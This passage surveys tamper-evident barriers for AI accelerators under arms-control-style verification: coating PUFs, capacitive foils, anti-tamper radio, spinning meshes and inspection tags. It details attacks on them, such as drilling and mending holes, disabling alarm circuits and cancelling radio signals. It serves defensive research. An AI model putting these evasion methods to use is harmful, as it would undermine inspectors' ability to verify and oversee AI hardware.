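In a bad case, the attacker reads the whole damaged fingerprint and also has the helper data. Tuyls and colleagues estimate that this leaves about 2⁵¹ candidates for a 128-bit key, so the attacker has in effect learned 77 bits. They describe this as "only a small amount of information on the key", which seems generous, since a cluster of computers testing a billion candidates per second would try them all in 26 days.

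The true figure may be higher. Their formula for the number of candidates is roughly

2^( n × (h(χ) − h(t)) )

where n is the length of the fingerprint, χ is the error rate the attacker faces from noise and damage together, and t is the error rate that the code can correct. With their published values (n = 174, χ ≈ 0.147 and t = 4/90), it gives about 2⁵⁹, which would keep the same cluster busy for 18 years. A state could afford a bigger cluster. In either case, a hole destroys only part of the key, and later work on foils sets out how many sensors a design needs to keep the rest out of reach.

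### How fine the particles should be

The coating holds more randomness than the chip can use. Tuyls and colleagues put it at 6.6 bits per sensor, of which they extract three. The 6.6 comes from a formula by Skoric, Maubach and colleagues (2006), in *Information-theoretic analysis of coating PUFs*, who modelled each sensor as a pair of parallel plates with coating between them. They found that the entropy of the coating, a measure in bits of how unpredictable it is, grows in proportion to

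√n · (log n)^{3/2}

Here n is the number of particles in a single straight row from one plate to the other. Smaller particles make n larger and so increase the entropy. Increasing n from 10 to 100, for example, would multiply the entropy by about nine.

Noise limits how fine the particles can usefully be. A sensor responds to all the particles near it at once, so when there are many small ones, their differences tend to average out. The possible readings become more numerous but also closer together, until the chip can no longer distinguish them. Skoric and colleagues found that when noise dominates, the number of bits a chip can extract falls as n rises.

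The best size is therefore somewhere in the middle. Very large particles don't work either. Tuyls and colleagues got enough variation between sensors only when the particles were not much bigger than the gaps in the sensor. The best value of n also depends on the noise, the shape of the sensor and the electrical properties of the materials, so a chip that measures more precisely should be able to use a finer coating.

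Roy, Klootwijk and colleagues (2009), in *Comb Capacitor Structures for On-Chip Physical Uncloneable Function*, later adjusted the coating's composition to get the widest possible spread of readings from comb-shaped sensors. They too concluded that the key's strength depends on this spread and on how accurately the chip can measure it.

### Why a memory-cell PUF is no substitute

The more common PUF, which uses the start-up values of memory cells, also lets a chip have a key without storing it. Maes's doctoral thesis, *Physically Unclonable Functions* (2012), classes this PUF as "intrinsic" and the coating PUF as "non-intrinsic". Memory cells are already part of an ordinary chip, whereas a manufacturer has to add the coating.

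Whether a PUF can reveal tampering depends on where its randomness is. In a memory-cell PUF, it is in the transistors, and an attacker can open the package above them without changing how they start up. The chip then derives the same key and signs whatever the inspector sends, so the signature identifies the chip but doesn't show whether anyone has opened it. With a coating PUF, the signature also shows that the coating is intact, apart from changes small enough for the error-correcting code to correct.

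Memory-cell PUFs, which vendors sometimes advertise as protection against physical attack, protect a key while the power is off. An AI chip with one would still need a separate barrier to record an intrusion.

Memory-cell PUFs are much easier to make, though. They are noisier than the Philips coating, with about 10 per cent of the bits changing between start-ups, according to van der Leest in *Hardware Intrinsic Security, from theory to practice*. But memory is cheap, so a designer can compensate by using more of it. One design in his slides needs about a kilobyte to produce a 128-bit key and is meant to fail less than once in a billion attempts, even if 21 per cent of the bits are wrong.

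### Why coating PUFs have stayed in the laboratory

Coating PUFs do not seem to have reached the market. Philips started a business unit for PUFs in 2006 and spun it out as Intrinsic-ID in 2008. Tuyls joined the company, but it built its products on memory cells. Van der Leest, who worked there, describes the coating PUF in his slides as "expensive to produce".

In 2015, another chipmaker, Maxim Integrated, filed a patent application for a PUF coating over an array of electrodes, with Parvarandeh as the inventor. The application shows some commercial interest, but it isn't evidence that Maxim developed a product.

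Heat is one technical obstacle. *Fabrication and Characterization of 2-Bit per Capacitor as Functional Structures* (Biba, Boche and colleagues, 2022) says that readings in earlier coating PUFs vary so little from sensor to sensor that warming the measuring equipment can change the bits. The reference sensor in the Philips design cancels changes that affect the whole chip equally, but presumably not the effect of a hot spot over some of the sensors. An AI accelerator heats up unevenly every time it starts a heavy job.

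Biba and colleagues tried to solve this by making the differences much larger. They mixed aluminium particles into a layer of glass, dissolved the particles to leave random holes, and put metal electrodes on top. In one version, capacitance ranged from 3 to 36 picofarads on the same chip. When they took one bit from each capacitor on a chip of this type, they found no errors in 200 measurements.

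Biba and colleagues took those measurements at 25 °C with a laboratory instrument, and they leave ageing, temperature changes and an on-chip measuring circuit to future work. By contrast, Intrinsic-ID says it has tested its memory-cell PUFs under temperature cycling, humidity and accelerated ageing, with millions of measurements. Biba and colleagues also did not test whether the chip can detect a hole, because their aim was to keep counterfeit chips out of cars.

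Ageing would be especially a problem in the Philips design, because the chip shuts down permanently after one failed check. If a coating changed over several years in a data centre, an honest owner could lose a working accelerator and appear to have tampered with it. A designer could let the code correct more errors, but this would also make small holes easier to hide.

The coating also has to be in direct contact with the chip, above sensors built into its top metal layer, so nobody could add it to accelerators already in use. The chip's designer and factory would have to cooperate from the start, and each chip would need its own enrolment.

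Even on a new chip, the sensors would cover very little of its area. The 58 sensors needed for a 128-bit key take up less than one square millimetre, while the largest GPU chips measure roughly 800 square millimetres. An attacker could work far from any sensor, so unless the chip had many more sensors, a coating could probably protect only the small area that handles the attestation key.

Tuyls and colleagues also left open how to protect the back of the chip, through which an attacker can reach the circuits without touching the coating. Makers usually mount large processors face down, so the back is the easiest side to reach once the cooler is off. The team had not finished checking whether the measuring circuit leaks information through its power use, timing or radio emissions.

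A coating protects only the chip beneath it. If the key leaves that chip, or if the owner can cheat by tampering with separate memory or the connections on the circuit board, the coating won't detect the attack. Maringer and Hiller point out that a PUF barrier around the whole board can also protect these other parts, including ones that could not resist an advanced attack on their own.

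## Foils and covers around a whole circuit board

In 2018, researchers at the German institute Fraunhofer AISEC and the Technical University of Munich presented B-TREPID, a foil that wraps around an entire circuit board. As with the Philips coating, the key comes from random differences in the foil. This key decrypts all the other secrets on the board, so a hole that changes the measurements of the foil makes them all unreadable.

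A later flat version, made with DSO National Laboratories in Singapore, covers the top or bottom of a board. Most of the published tests are on this cover, and *Secure Physical Enclosures from Covers with Tamper-Resistance* (Immler, Obermaier and colleagues, 2019) describes them.

The group wanted to get rid of the battery that conventional meshes need even in transit. Extreme heat or cold in a lorry can trigger the tamper response of a battery-backed module, so manufacturers usually ship these modules by priority service, in insulated boxes with gel packs. A board inside a capacitive foil can be shipped switched off.

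### Crossing electrodes

The cover is a flexible circuit board 140 millimetres square and about a quarter of a millimetre thick. Ordinary electronics factories can make it, so a buyer does not need a specialist supplier. The cover has two layers of 16 long copper electrodes each, and the electrodes in one layer run across those in the other. Grounded copper shields above and below keep out interference.

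Wherever two electrodes cross, they form a tiny capacitor. Each electrode in the upper layer crosses each one in the lower layer about 1,800 times, and the circuit measures all of those crossings together. With 16 electrodes in each layer, this gives 256 capacitances of roughly 50 picofarads each. They differ slightly because etching leaves the copper tracks with rough edges and uneven dimensions. The cover relies on this variation, so it doesn't need the random particles that Philips had to mix into its coating.

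These flaws are small. The useful variation has a standard deviation of about 30 femtofarads, less than a thousandth of the capacitance itself, so the circuit measures differences directly. It drives two neighbouring electrodes in one layer with opposite sine waves and measures the current in an electrode of the other layer. If the two capacitances are C and C + ΔC, the current is

I = jωV·C − jωV·(C + ΔC) = −jωV·ΔC

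where V is the driving voltage, ω is its angular frequency, and j marks a quarter-cycle shift between voltage and current. The large shared part, C, cancels out. Measuring in pairs halves the number of values, so the cover has 128 of them, known as cells.

A single reading of a cell has noise of about 1.7 femtofarads, and averaging ten readings cuts this to about 0.5. One pass over all 128 cells takes 38 milliseconds, so the ten passes used to derive a key take about 0.4 seconds. The measuring system uses 0.6 watts.

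The B-TREPID envelope is 18.5 by 9 centimetres and has the same number of electrodes. In *The Wiretap Channel for Capacitive PUF-Based Security Enclosures*, Garb, Xhemrishi and colleagues (2022) analysed measurements from 50 envelopes and 115 covers and found that both designs respond the same way to outside influences. Results for the cover should therefore broadly apply to the envelope.

Immler and colleagues X-rayed a cover in two and three dimensions to see whether an attacker could learn the values without touching the foil. The X-rays showed the tracks through the copper shield, but not the tiny irregularities that determine the key. Even with a better scanner, an attacker would have to add up measurements over 1,800 crossings to calculate each capacitance, and the measurement errors would accumulate.

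### Checks at power-up and during operation

At power-on, the circuit first tests every electrode for breaks and short circuits by sending a signal into one end and checking for it at the other. If the electrodes pass, it measures the capacitances and reconstructs the key with helper data, as the Philips chip does. The key decrypts the board's software and secrets, and the board starts.

This start-up check covers any tampering that happened while the power was off. But once the board is running, it holds its secrets in ordinary memory in readable form. A hole drilled then changes the next measurement but does not erase the secrets. The running board therefore needs a detector and an erasing circuit, as the battery-backed meshes do, although it can power them from its normal supply.

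During operation, the circuit alternates between testing for breaks and measuring capacitance. It erases the secrets if a cell's value has moved too far from its start-up value or changed too much since the previous measurement. It also measures each of the 256 capacitances individually rather than in pairs, and raises the alarm if one differs too much from the average of all 256. In the group's tests, 15 per cent was a suitable limit for this difference.

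The test for breaks is the quickest of these because it needs only a simple comparison of voltages. Speed matters because an attacker could try to break through and disable the alarm at the same time. As a precaution, the measuring unit constantly sends two separate "heartbeat" signals to the rest of the board, which erases its secrets if they stop. The board also needs enough stored energy to finish erasing if somebody cuts the power.

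A board needs both kinds of check. The monitoring stops when the power goes off, and the start-up check comes too late for an attack on a running board, because the attacker may have copied the key before the next restart. An AI accelerator might run for months without restarting, so most of the time its protection would depend on a detector reacting in time. The self-destroying key would matter mainly when somebody switched the accelerator off.

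### Drilling holes and mending them

The tracks and the gaps between them are each 100 micrometres wide, so a hole 300 micrometres across cuts at least one electrode in each layer, wherever it is. This resolution is about the same as that of the mesh around IBM's cards and finer than that of the mesh in one of HP's Atalla modules, which passed FIPS 140 Level 4 with tracks a millimetre wide. Even so, Immler and colleagues say only that they are aiming for something comparable to Level 3.

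The researchers drilled into several covers with a small rotary tool. The test for breaks would have detected every hole that cut an electrode, so they switched it off to see how well the key worked on its own.

One 300-micrometre hole near the start of an electrode changed the values of all but one of the 128 cells. A hole at the centre of an electrode changed 47. The effect spreads this far because each electrode belongs to many cells. Cutting a driven electrode disturbs all 16 cells of its pair, and cutting a receiving electrode disturbs 8. A hole cuts both kinds of electrode, which share one cell, so it disturbs at least 16 + 8 − 1 = 23 cells, or 18 per cent. The group estimates that an attacker would have to guess at least 80 bits to replace them.

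Repairing the damage considerably reduces what an attacker has to guess. In one test the team made a hole 5 millimetres wide, big enough to hold a probe over a chip and pick up its electromagnetic emissions. They then reconnected the four cut electrodes with very thin copper wire. Only 18 cells still had the wrong value, which leaves about 62 bits to guess. The team had made the attack easier by opening the chip in advance, leaving out the heatsink, and mending one layer from the inside before mounting the cover.

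When the team repaired a 300-micrometre hole, only 8 cells were wrong. At the team's figure of 3.46 bits per cell, an attacker would have to guess about 28 bits to correct them, which takes some 200 million guesses. An ordinary computer can work through these quickly. The attacker would still need to read the other 120 cells through that one hole, and the team knew of no way to do this.

In both repair tests, the separately measured capacitances were still clearly wrong, so the board would have raised an alarm. But that alarm is a circuit's yes-or-no decision, much like the signal from the early smart-card sensors, and the key does not depend on it. An attacker who disabled the circuit would only have to deal with the 8 wrong cells. Immler and colleagues expect the circuit to be difficult to disable because its logic is inside a complex chip. They may later make the key depend on these capacitances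 too.

The team could not test a "Frankenstein" attack, in which someone patches the hole with a piece of another cover, because their laser could not cut the material. They expect a patch to be detectable because covers vary between manufacturers and even between batches. The tests also left out the potting resin that a finished product would have. The resin would make drilling and mending the cover harder.

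A 200-micrometre hole cuts at least one electrode, but a 100-micrometre hole can miss them all. In 2019 the group thought laser drilling impractical because lasers tend to make cone-shaped holes that are wider at the top. Three years later, Garb and colleagues wrote that a laser can make holes just tens of micrometres wide. They rely on depth for protection instead, because a deeper hole has to be wider and the shafts of commercial probe needles are too thick for the smallest holes. A state could presumably have thinner needles made.

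### Heat, humidity and age

Warming the cover shifts all its capacitances. The circuit removes most of the shift by subtracting the average of each group of 16 cells, because the cells in a group tend to drift together. The 2019 tests covered one board and three covers from −20 to +60 °C. In a group of cells that the team considered representative, the remaining drift was under about 1.7 femtofarads (130 points on the instrument's scale).

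The circuit sorts the readings into intervals, as the Philips chip does. The team used intervals of equal width and calculated the width as

width = 2 × 3.29 × noise + 2 × drift

With noise of 39 points after averaging and drift of 130, the interval width comes to about 517 points, rounded to 500. With the factor of 3.29, noise alone pushes about one reading in a thousand into the wrong interval. Roughly half of the width allows for drift caused by heat.

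Garb and colleagues later re-examined the temperature data from the 2019 study and found much more drift. After the same correction, most changes were within 700 points, and the largest was 1,500, at 60 °C. Using 700 in the formula makes the intervals more than three times as wide, so a cell could shift by about 800 points without affecting the key, whether the cause was heat or a drill. Garb and colleagues designed their error-correcting code for only +5 to +35 °C, to match the operating temperatures of existing HSMs.

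To simulate ageing, Immler and colleagues dried covers at 110 °C, exposed them to 90 °C at 85 per cent humidity, and dried them again, repeating the cycle several times. Most cells ended up within 30 points of their original values. The rest were in the folded flaps, which could move because nothing held them in place. The test did not include the measuring circuit, which would age alongside the cover in a real product.

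If ageing becomes a problem, the group proposes enrolling the device again in the field. FORTRESS (2021), a later version of the envelope, includes this in its key management. Garb and colleagues explain that a random number generator produces the key and the foil's values only protect it, so the device can choose a new key and enrol again, for example after transport. It can also create further key pairs to prove its identity.

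This is convenient for a bank, but risky if the owner is the suspect. An owner who could start a new enrolment could drill through the foil, tamper with the hardware inside, and enrol the damaged foil as if it were new. Inspectors would have to control enrolment themselves, or treat any key they had not recorded as a sign of tampering.

### Forgiving heat without forgiving a hole

In the 2019 tests, heat usually put fewer than three to five cells in the wrong interval, while the mended 300-micrometre hole put eight there. The error-correcting code therefore has to correct more cells than heat usually disturbs, but fewer than eight. A code that corrects eight lets a drilled and mended board start normally and sign whatever the inspector sends, but with one that corrects only three, a hot day could disable an honest owner's machine.

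An attacker can also choose the conditions, and Immler and colleagues point out that the best time to attack is when the board is at its enrolment temperature. Temperature then causes no errors, so the whole error allowance is available to mask the errors caused by the hole.

One way to tell heat from a hole is by the size of the shifts, since heat moves many cells a little while a hole tends to move some cells a lot. Immler and Uppund tried "limited magnitude" codes, which correct a reading that has shifted into a nearby interval but leave larger shifts alone. This should work well against a crude hole. A careful repair is harder to catch because it is meant to make the large shifts small.

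Designers of other PUFs often ignore the least reliable cells. Garb and colleagues reject this for enclosures because it creates blind spots where a hole would damage only cells that the key does not use.

### Two receivers of one signal

Garb and colleagues turned instead to the wiretap channel, a model that Aaron Wyner introduced in 1975. In this model, a sender's message reaches the intended receiver with a little noise, and an eavesdropper gets a worse copy. Wyner showed that the sender can encode the message so that the receiver recovers it and the eavesdropper learns almost nothing. The gap in quality between the two copies limits how long the secret message can be.

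With a foil, the signal is the set of values from enrolment. The two receivers are the device, which measures the intact foil each time it starts, and an attacker, who has drilled through the foil and measures what is left of it.

Suppose each cell gives the device I bits of reliable information, and the hole destroys a fraction p of the cells. The attacker then gets (1 − p) × I bits per cell on average, so the secret part is

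I − (1 − p) × I = p × I

The key can therefore be only as strong as the information that the hole destroys, because the attacker can read the cells that survive. A code built on this principle also stops a drilled board from starting normally, since the board has the same damaged readings as the attacker.

Garb and colleagues built such a code for the 128 cells, with eight intervals per cell. They simulated how often the device and the attacker would each misread every position in the encoded message, and sorted the positions accordingly:

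- Positions that both would misread hold a fixed value.
- Positions that both would read correctly hold random padding.
- Positions that only the device would read correctly hold the secret.

The device could read 102 positions reliably, but the attacker could also read 22 of them, which left 80 for the secret. Garb and colleagues calculated that an attacker would have to guess 100 bits, and that the device would fail to recover its key only a few times in a million starts. Requiring more reliable positions reduced security. The attacker would have to guess 163 bits if the researchers accepted positions that the device misread up to 5 per cent of the time, but only 100 bits if they lowered that limit to one in a million.

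Maringer and Hiller showed that even the figure of 100 bits is too high. A 300-micrometre hole is certain to destroy only 23 cells, and with eight intervals each cell holds three bits. The attacker is therefore missing at most 69 bits, and no code can make them guess more than that. Maringer and Hiller also calculated that any scheme of this kind whose helper data reveals none of the secret needs at least 389 cells for 100 bits of security at that reliability, but the foil has only 128. The German cybersecurity agency BSI recommends at least 120 bits.

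### How many cells a foil needs

Maringer and Hiller then calculated how many cells would be enough to protect against two kinds of attacker. Both attackers drill while the device is switched off and know which cells they have destroyed.

The "digital" attacker makes one hole and taps a single wire between the measuring circuit and the part that computes the key. When the device starts, the attacker copies one set of readings, including noise, before the device detects the damage and locks. The hole destroys 23 of the 128 cells (18 per cent), as in the drilling tests.

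The "analog" attacker taps the foil's own signals with better equipment. Maringer and Hiller assume, very cautiously, that this attacker can take unlimited measurements and remove all the noise. The attacker can then measure the surviving cells more accurately than the device can. Reaching so many wires takes more holes, so Maringer and Hiller assume twice the damage, 36 per cent, but do not justify that figure in detail.

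The formula above would be nearly exact for a foil with an unlimited number of cells. With three-bit readings, each cell gives the device about 2.98 reliable bits, of which 18 per cent, or about 0.54 bits, is secret. A 128-bit key would then need about 239 cells.

A real foil needs more because luck matters when there are only a few hundred cells. The code has to work even on a start with unusually bad noise, and it has to keep the secret even if the attacker's readings come out unusually well. For the digital attacker, the greatest possible number of secret bits per cell is roughly

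R = C − √(V/n) × Q⁻¹(ε + δ)

Here C is the ideal value of 0.54, n is the number of cells, and V describes how much the information varies from cell to cell. The permitted chance of failure is ε, and δ limits how much can leak to the attacker. Q⁻¹ converts ε and δ into a safety margin, which grows as they shrink. The penalty falls only with the square root of n, so it is still large at a few hundred cells.

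The table gives their results for 128-bit security and a key-recovery failure rate of one in a million starts, assuming that a reading is equally likely to fall into any interval.

| Attacker | Cells destroyed | Bits read per cell | Cells needed at minimum | Cells known to be enough |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digital | 18% | 2 | 606 | 1,399 |
| Digital | 18% | 3 | 459 | 1,508 |
| Digital | 10% | 2 | 1,117 | 2,664 |
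| Digital | 10% | 3 | 850 | 3,178 |
| Analog | 36% | 2 | 417 | 1,399 |
| Analog | 36% | 3 | 239 | 1,511 |

The 459 cells given in Maringer and Hiller's abstract are thus a minimum. With three-bit readings, a foil with fewer cells cannot reach 128 bits against the digital attacker, but nobody has shown that 459 are enough. With two-bit readings, about 1,400 are enough against either attacker. The true requirement is somewhere in between. The gap is wide partly because the minimum also allows for schemes in which enrolment and a later start could exchange messages in both directions, while helper data only goes from enrolment to the later start.

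The minimums for the analog attacker look lower only because the method used to derive them is weak. It doesn't account for the advantage of noise-free measurement, and Maringer and Hiller expect the resulting bounds to be poor.

Cutting the failure rate from one in a million to one in a billion raises the number known to be enough against the digital attacker only from 1,399 to 1,400. But reading each cell more finely, with four bits, raises the number known to be enough against the analog attacker to nearly 6,000, because the device starts to misread fine details that this attacker can see clearly.

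Maringer and Hiller consider it feasible to increase the foil from 128 cells to 1,400 by using finer tracks. This would take about 54 electrodes in each layer instead of 16. If the tracks stayed 100 micrometres wide, each capacitance would have far fewer crossings, and its random variation would shrink to about a third, according to the 2019 group's statistical model. The noise would not shrink with it, so the calculation behind the 1,400 cells would no longer hold.

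With 54 electrodes in each layer, a hole that cuts one in each would also ruin a smaller share of the cells, about 5 per cent instead of 18. The table shows how quickly the requirement grows as that share falls. The designer would therefore have to arrange the electrodes so that one small hole cuts several of them.

Tracks about 30 micrometres wide would keep the number of crossings per capacitance roughly the same. Immler and colleagues report that some manufacturers can already make 25-micrometre tracks. They chose 100 micrometres for their prototype because finer tracks have more defects, which means more rejected covers and a higher cost.

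These figures all assume that the attacker doesn't repair the hole. The mended 300-micrometre hole disturbed only 8 of 128 cells, about 6 per cent. At that rate, even the ideal formula gives nearly 690 cells instead of 239, before any allowance for bad luck. The 2019 group would rather make the foil harder to mend, either with a special material for the tracks or with random particles in the insulating layer, much as Philips did with its coating. However, an ordinary electronics factory could then no longer make the foil.

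## Barriers read by radio, motion, light or eye

Meshes and foils need fine conductors, which are hard to make without defects, so several groups have looked for ways to detect intrusion without them. One fills the case with radio waves, another spins a coarse mesh too fast for anyone to work on it, and a third coats the circuit board with a layer that carries light. Arms-control laboratories have developed barriers with no electronics, which an inspector checks for signs of intrusion by photographing them or looking at them.

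### Radio waves inside the case

Inside a metal case, a radio signal reaches the receiver by many routes because it bounces off the walls, circuit boards, cables and fans. The arriving copies reinforce each other at some frequencies and cancel out at others. The received strength at each frequency therefore depends on where everything in the case is, so pushing in a metal object from outside changes it.

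Staat, Tobisch and colleagues, in *Anti-Tamper Radio*, turned this effect into a tamper detector. Two antennas inside the case measure the signal at 500 frequencies between 2 and 9 gigahertz. The device stores the first measurement as a reference and compares each later one with it. If the strength at one frequency was a at the start and is b now, the difference counts as

d = (a − b)² / (a² + b²)

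The score d is 0 when nothing has changed and approaches 1 when the two values are very different. A signal that has dropped by half scores 0.2, and one that has dropped by a tenth scores about 0.006. The division gives weak frequencies as much influence as strong ones. The device averages d over all the frequencies and raises an alarm if the average exceeds a threshold. The computer then erases its secrets.

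To test this, the team had a robot push metal needles through holes already drilled in the lid. In an empty aluminium box, the radio reliably detected a needle 0.1 millimetres thick once it was 16 millimetres deep.

A working server is a harder test, because the fans move and the parts expand as they warm up. The team used a Dell rack server and switched its processors between idle and full load for ten days. This time the needle was 1 millimetre thick and went 40 millimetres deep. Before the attacks began, the device took 300 measurements under varying load, then ignored the 30 per cent of frequencies that had fluctuated most. It detected the needle at 114 to 116 of 117 holes when using a laboratory instrument, depending on when the team tested, and at 90 to 108 when using radio chips that cost less than five dollars each.

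Neither version raised a false alarm, but only because the team set the threshold high enough to avoid any in the data they had already collected. An owner would have to set the threshold in advance and keep it for years.

The 117 holes were also a favourable selection from the 170 in the lid that a needle could go through. Most of the others led to parts of the server that the antennas covered poorly, though more antennas might fix that. The radio field is also weak close to the walls. In the empty box, the needle had little effect until it was about 10 millimetres in. The server's main board sits near the bottom of the case, so an attacker coming from below could probably reach it through this less sensitive region. Staat and colleagues think only a redesign of the server would solve this.

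Petrie and Aarne, who list radio among the options for AI accelerators, point out that the tests covered only metal needles. The team suggest that an attacker might use a plastic needle carrying a very thin wire, which would put much less metal in the case, but they did not test this. A real attacker would have to drill, which the robot did not, and drilling should make the attack easier to detect. However, the radio equipment sat outside the case, where a finished product could not leave it, and nobody deliberately tried to defeat the system.

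### Fans, and an attacker with a spare computer

Transmitting across seven gigahertz of spectrum may break radio regulations. Shaygan Tabar, Elders-Boll and colleagues (2025), in *Anti-Tamper Radio meets Reconfigurable Intelligent Surface for System-Level Tamper Detection*, tried using only 20 megahertz, about the width of a Wi-Fi channel. They used a desktop computer and a thinner needle, 0.3 millimetres across, which they inserted 20 millimetres deep at each of 250 positions.

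They also put a small panel with 64 reflecting elements inside the case. Software can switch each element between two ways of reflecting radio waves, which changes how the signal travels. The table gives their results at one frequency, with the panel either on random settings or on a setting chosen to keep the signal steady while a fan was running.

| Panel setting | Fan | Threshold set with | Needles missed | False alarms |
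|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random (average) | Off | Fan off | 24% | 0% |
| Random (average) | On | Fan off | 7% | 83% |
| Random (average) | On | Fan on | 77% | 0% |
| Chosen | On | Fan off | 20% | 2.4% |
| Chosen | On | Fan on | 23% | 0% |

With random settings, a single fan made the detector either raise false alarms most of the time or miss three needles in four. The chosen setting removed nearly all of the fan's effect, but the detector still missed about one needle in five. Even a false alarm rate of 2.4 per cent is high for a device that measures constantly. At four measurements a second, the speed of the instrument in the earlier server test, it would mean a false alarm about every ten seconds.

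These results look much worse than 114 out of 117, but the needle was smaller and the frequency band was hundreds of times narrower. With the full seven gigahertz and a fixed panel setting, the same desktop set-up missed no needles. A designer therefore has to trade better detection against using less of the radio spectrum, and the panel eases this trade-off.

The panel also helps against an attacker who has an identical computer to practise on. Such an attacker could measure how a needle changes the signal, then transmit a second signal that cancels the change. When Shaygan Tabar and colleagues simulated this, the cancelling signal hid most of the needle's effect if the attacker knew the panel's setting. If the panel used random settings and the attacker had to use an average signal, the radio missed fewer than 10 per cent of the needles at the best frequencies. This attack is more realistic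 for the owner of a data centre, who has thousands of nearly identical machines, than for a thief. The protection would then depend on keeping the panel's settings secret from the owner.

Like a conventional mesh, an anti-tamper radio records an intrusion by erasing a key, so it needs constant power, from a battery if necessary, and must treat any power loss as an intrusion. Staat and colleagues consider it an advantage that a technician can open the case for repairs, close it, and take a new reference measurement. Inspectors would have to control the new measurement, as they would the re-enrolment of a foil.

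### A mesh that will not keep still

Götte and Scheuermann (2022), in *Can't Touch This*, make a coarse mesh hard to attack by spinning it. In their inertial hardware security module, a cage of ordinary printed circuit boards containing the mesh rotates around a stationary computer. Power and data can reach the computer through a hollow shaft.

An attacker can either work on the mesh while it moves or stop it first. To detect braking, the cage carries an accelerometer like those that car makers use to detect crashes. The acceleration it measures is

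a = ω²r

where ω is the speed of rotation and r is the distance from the axis. At 1,000 revolutions per minute and 10 centimetres from the axis, this is about 110 times the force of gravity. Slowing the cage to half speed cuts the reading to a quarter, which even a cheap sensor can detect. Ordinary disturbances are tiny by comparison. The 2011 Tohoku earthquake in Japan shook the ground at about 0.3 times gravity, so Götte and Scheuermann expect few false alarms from passing trains or clumsy technicians.

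Working on the moving mesh is difficult too. Nobody could ride along with it, because the forces at that speed are about five times what a person can withstand for more than a few seconds. A robot would have to match the cage's speed to within 0.05 revolutions per minute to stay over the same 5-millimetre spot for ten seconds. A small hole would be of little use, because it would move with the mesh around the stationary computer. The attacker would have to disable a large enough piece of the mesh to get a stationary probe in.

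The cage can have gaps, as long as the mesh sweeps over every part of the surface once per turn. At 1,000 revolutions per minute, a turn takes 60 milliseconds, so the mesh would hit a probe pushed through a gap within that time. The gaps also let air pass through freely, which a potted module doesn't allow, and the cage could act as a fan.

The prototype has room for one or two Raspberry Pis, which are credit-card-sized computers. A lamp shining on solar cells powers the electronics on the cage, and an infrared link carries the data. With its frame clamped to a workbench, the prototype exceeded 1,000 revolutions per minute and everything kept working. The accelerometer readings agreed well with the formula, and the largest error was about 8 per cent, at the low speed of 95 revolutions per minute.

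This is decent evidence that the braking sensor works, but little evidence about the mesh, because Götte and Scheuermann took off the vertical strips for that test and did not attack the device. Their view that no one could build a good enough attack robot is an estimate, and a state might spend far more on the problem than they had in mind. The prototype also has a known weak spot at the shaft, where the mesh moves slowly and has a hole. They suggest covering this spot from the inside with a second spinning disc, which they have not built.

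By a high estimate, the motor uses about 10 watts. A large laptop battery would keep the cage turning for about ten hours, and a two-day courier delivery would take five to ten such batteries. Unlike a potted module, the device can go back into service after a repair. The operator would give a trusted technician a cryptographic token that permits a shutdown during a set period. Under a treaty, the operator is the suspect, so the inspectors would have to issue the token.

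The shape is awkward for a data centre. The Dell server from the radio tests is 45 centimetres wide and 9 high. A cage spinning around its long axis would sweep out a cylinder about 46 centimetres across, as tall as five of those servers. Enclosing a whole stack would make more sense, but then one worn bearing could take every accelerator in the stack out of service.

### A coating that carries light

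The radio and the spinning cage both need power from the day they leave the factory, which a lot of military equipment can't supply. *Secure Embedded Systems* (Vai, Whelihan and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of a small surveillance drone that may well come down in hostile territory. It notes that it is hard to keep an intrusion sensor powered in equipment left unattended for long periods. Vai and Whelihan's group at MIT Lincoln Laboratory, a US defence research centre, instead developed an optical PUF that engineers can add to a finished circuit board.

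The coating is a waveguide, a transparent layer that traps light as an optical fibre does. Light sources on the board shine into the layer, and an image sensor records the light that comes out elsewhere. Small irregularities in the coating affect the light's path, so every board produces a different pattern, and the device computes its key from that pattern. If someone cuts or peels the coating, the light takes different paths and the device computes the wrong key. In the drone, a security coprocessor uses the key when it checks the software at start-up.

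In *Optical physical unclonable function*, Vai, Gettings and Geis (2017) present the approach for commercial as well as military systems. In *phosphor-loaded waveguide*, a later MIT patent application from the same laboratory, Burke, Geis and colleagues (2021) describe a version with phosphor, which absorbs light and re-emits it at a different wavelength.

The coating's main appeal for AI hardware is that it can be applied after the board is finished. Unlike the Philips coating, it could in principle be added to hardware that someone else designed, though the board would need a place for its light sources and image sensor.

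Like the foil, the coating can't erase a key that is already in memory, and heat and ageing can alter how a polymer carries light. Maringer and Hiller say their calculations for the foil can be adapted to such waveguides, so the strength of the key would also depend on how much of the pattern a small hole spoils. Using the coating on accelerators would require drilling, mending and heating tests as thorough as those done on the foil.

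### Patterns for an inspector's camera

A device that monitors itself has to contain its own measuring equipment. Götte and Scheuermann point out that a seal only has to hold the evidence until somebody examines it, which can happen in a laboratory with much better instruments. The barrier is therefore cheap and needs no battery.

Sandia National Laboratories, a US nuclear weapons laboratory, developed the reflective-particle tag for arms control late in the Cold War. Negotiators wanted to limit the number of missiles on each side, and inspectors needed a way to tell whether they had already counted a missile. The tag is a patch of clear resin full of tiny reflective mineral flakes, applied directly to the object. The flakes set at random positions and angles, so nobody, not even the person who applied the tag, can copy it.

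The inspector photographs the tag several times, lit from a different direction each time. Each flake acts as a small mirror, so different flakes glint in each picture. A forger can't just print a copy of one photograph, because a flat print looks much the same under light from any direction.

On the next visit, the inspector takes the same pictures, and software aligns them with the old ones and counts how many bright spots appear in both. Suppose the reference pictures show 200 spots. A year later, the same tag might match 190 of them because dirt covers a few flakes, while a different tag might match 10 by chance. Any threshold between 10 and 190 would expose a swapped tag. But if the owner cuts the tag in half to open a lid and carefully glues it back together, it might match 170. To catch this, the threshold must lie between 170 and 190, and an honest owner with a dusty machine room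 could then fail the test.

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which monitors nuclear material around the world, relies on the same principle. According to Götte and Scheuermann, one of its metal seals contains random scratches and blobs of solder, while another has randomly cut optical fibres. Prototypes of the second used glitter in plastic. The agency records the pattern when it attaches the seal and compares it in a laboratory when the seal comes back. It also has an electronic seal that can report remotely, but the reporting box needs its own protective mesh.

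Researchers are still working on how to distinguish wear from tampering. Purdue University offers licences for a method that uses machine learning to check patterns of gold nanoparticles on chips. On its sales page, the university claims an accuracy of 97.6 per cent under worst-case assumptions about tampering. If the same error rate applied to untouched chips, an inspection of 10,000 untouched accelerators would still wrongly flag about 240.

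A tag also protects only the spot it covers. Someone can drill through the side of a case and leave the tag on the lid intact, so tags are most useful across the joints of a case whose walls are hard to repair invisibly.

### Walls that change colour

Sandia has also worked on enclosures whose walls change colour permanently at any point where somebody pierces them. An inspector can see the mark without a camera or a reference image.

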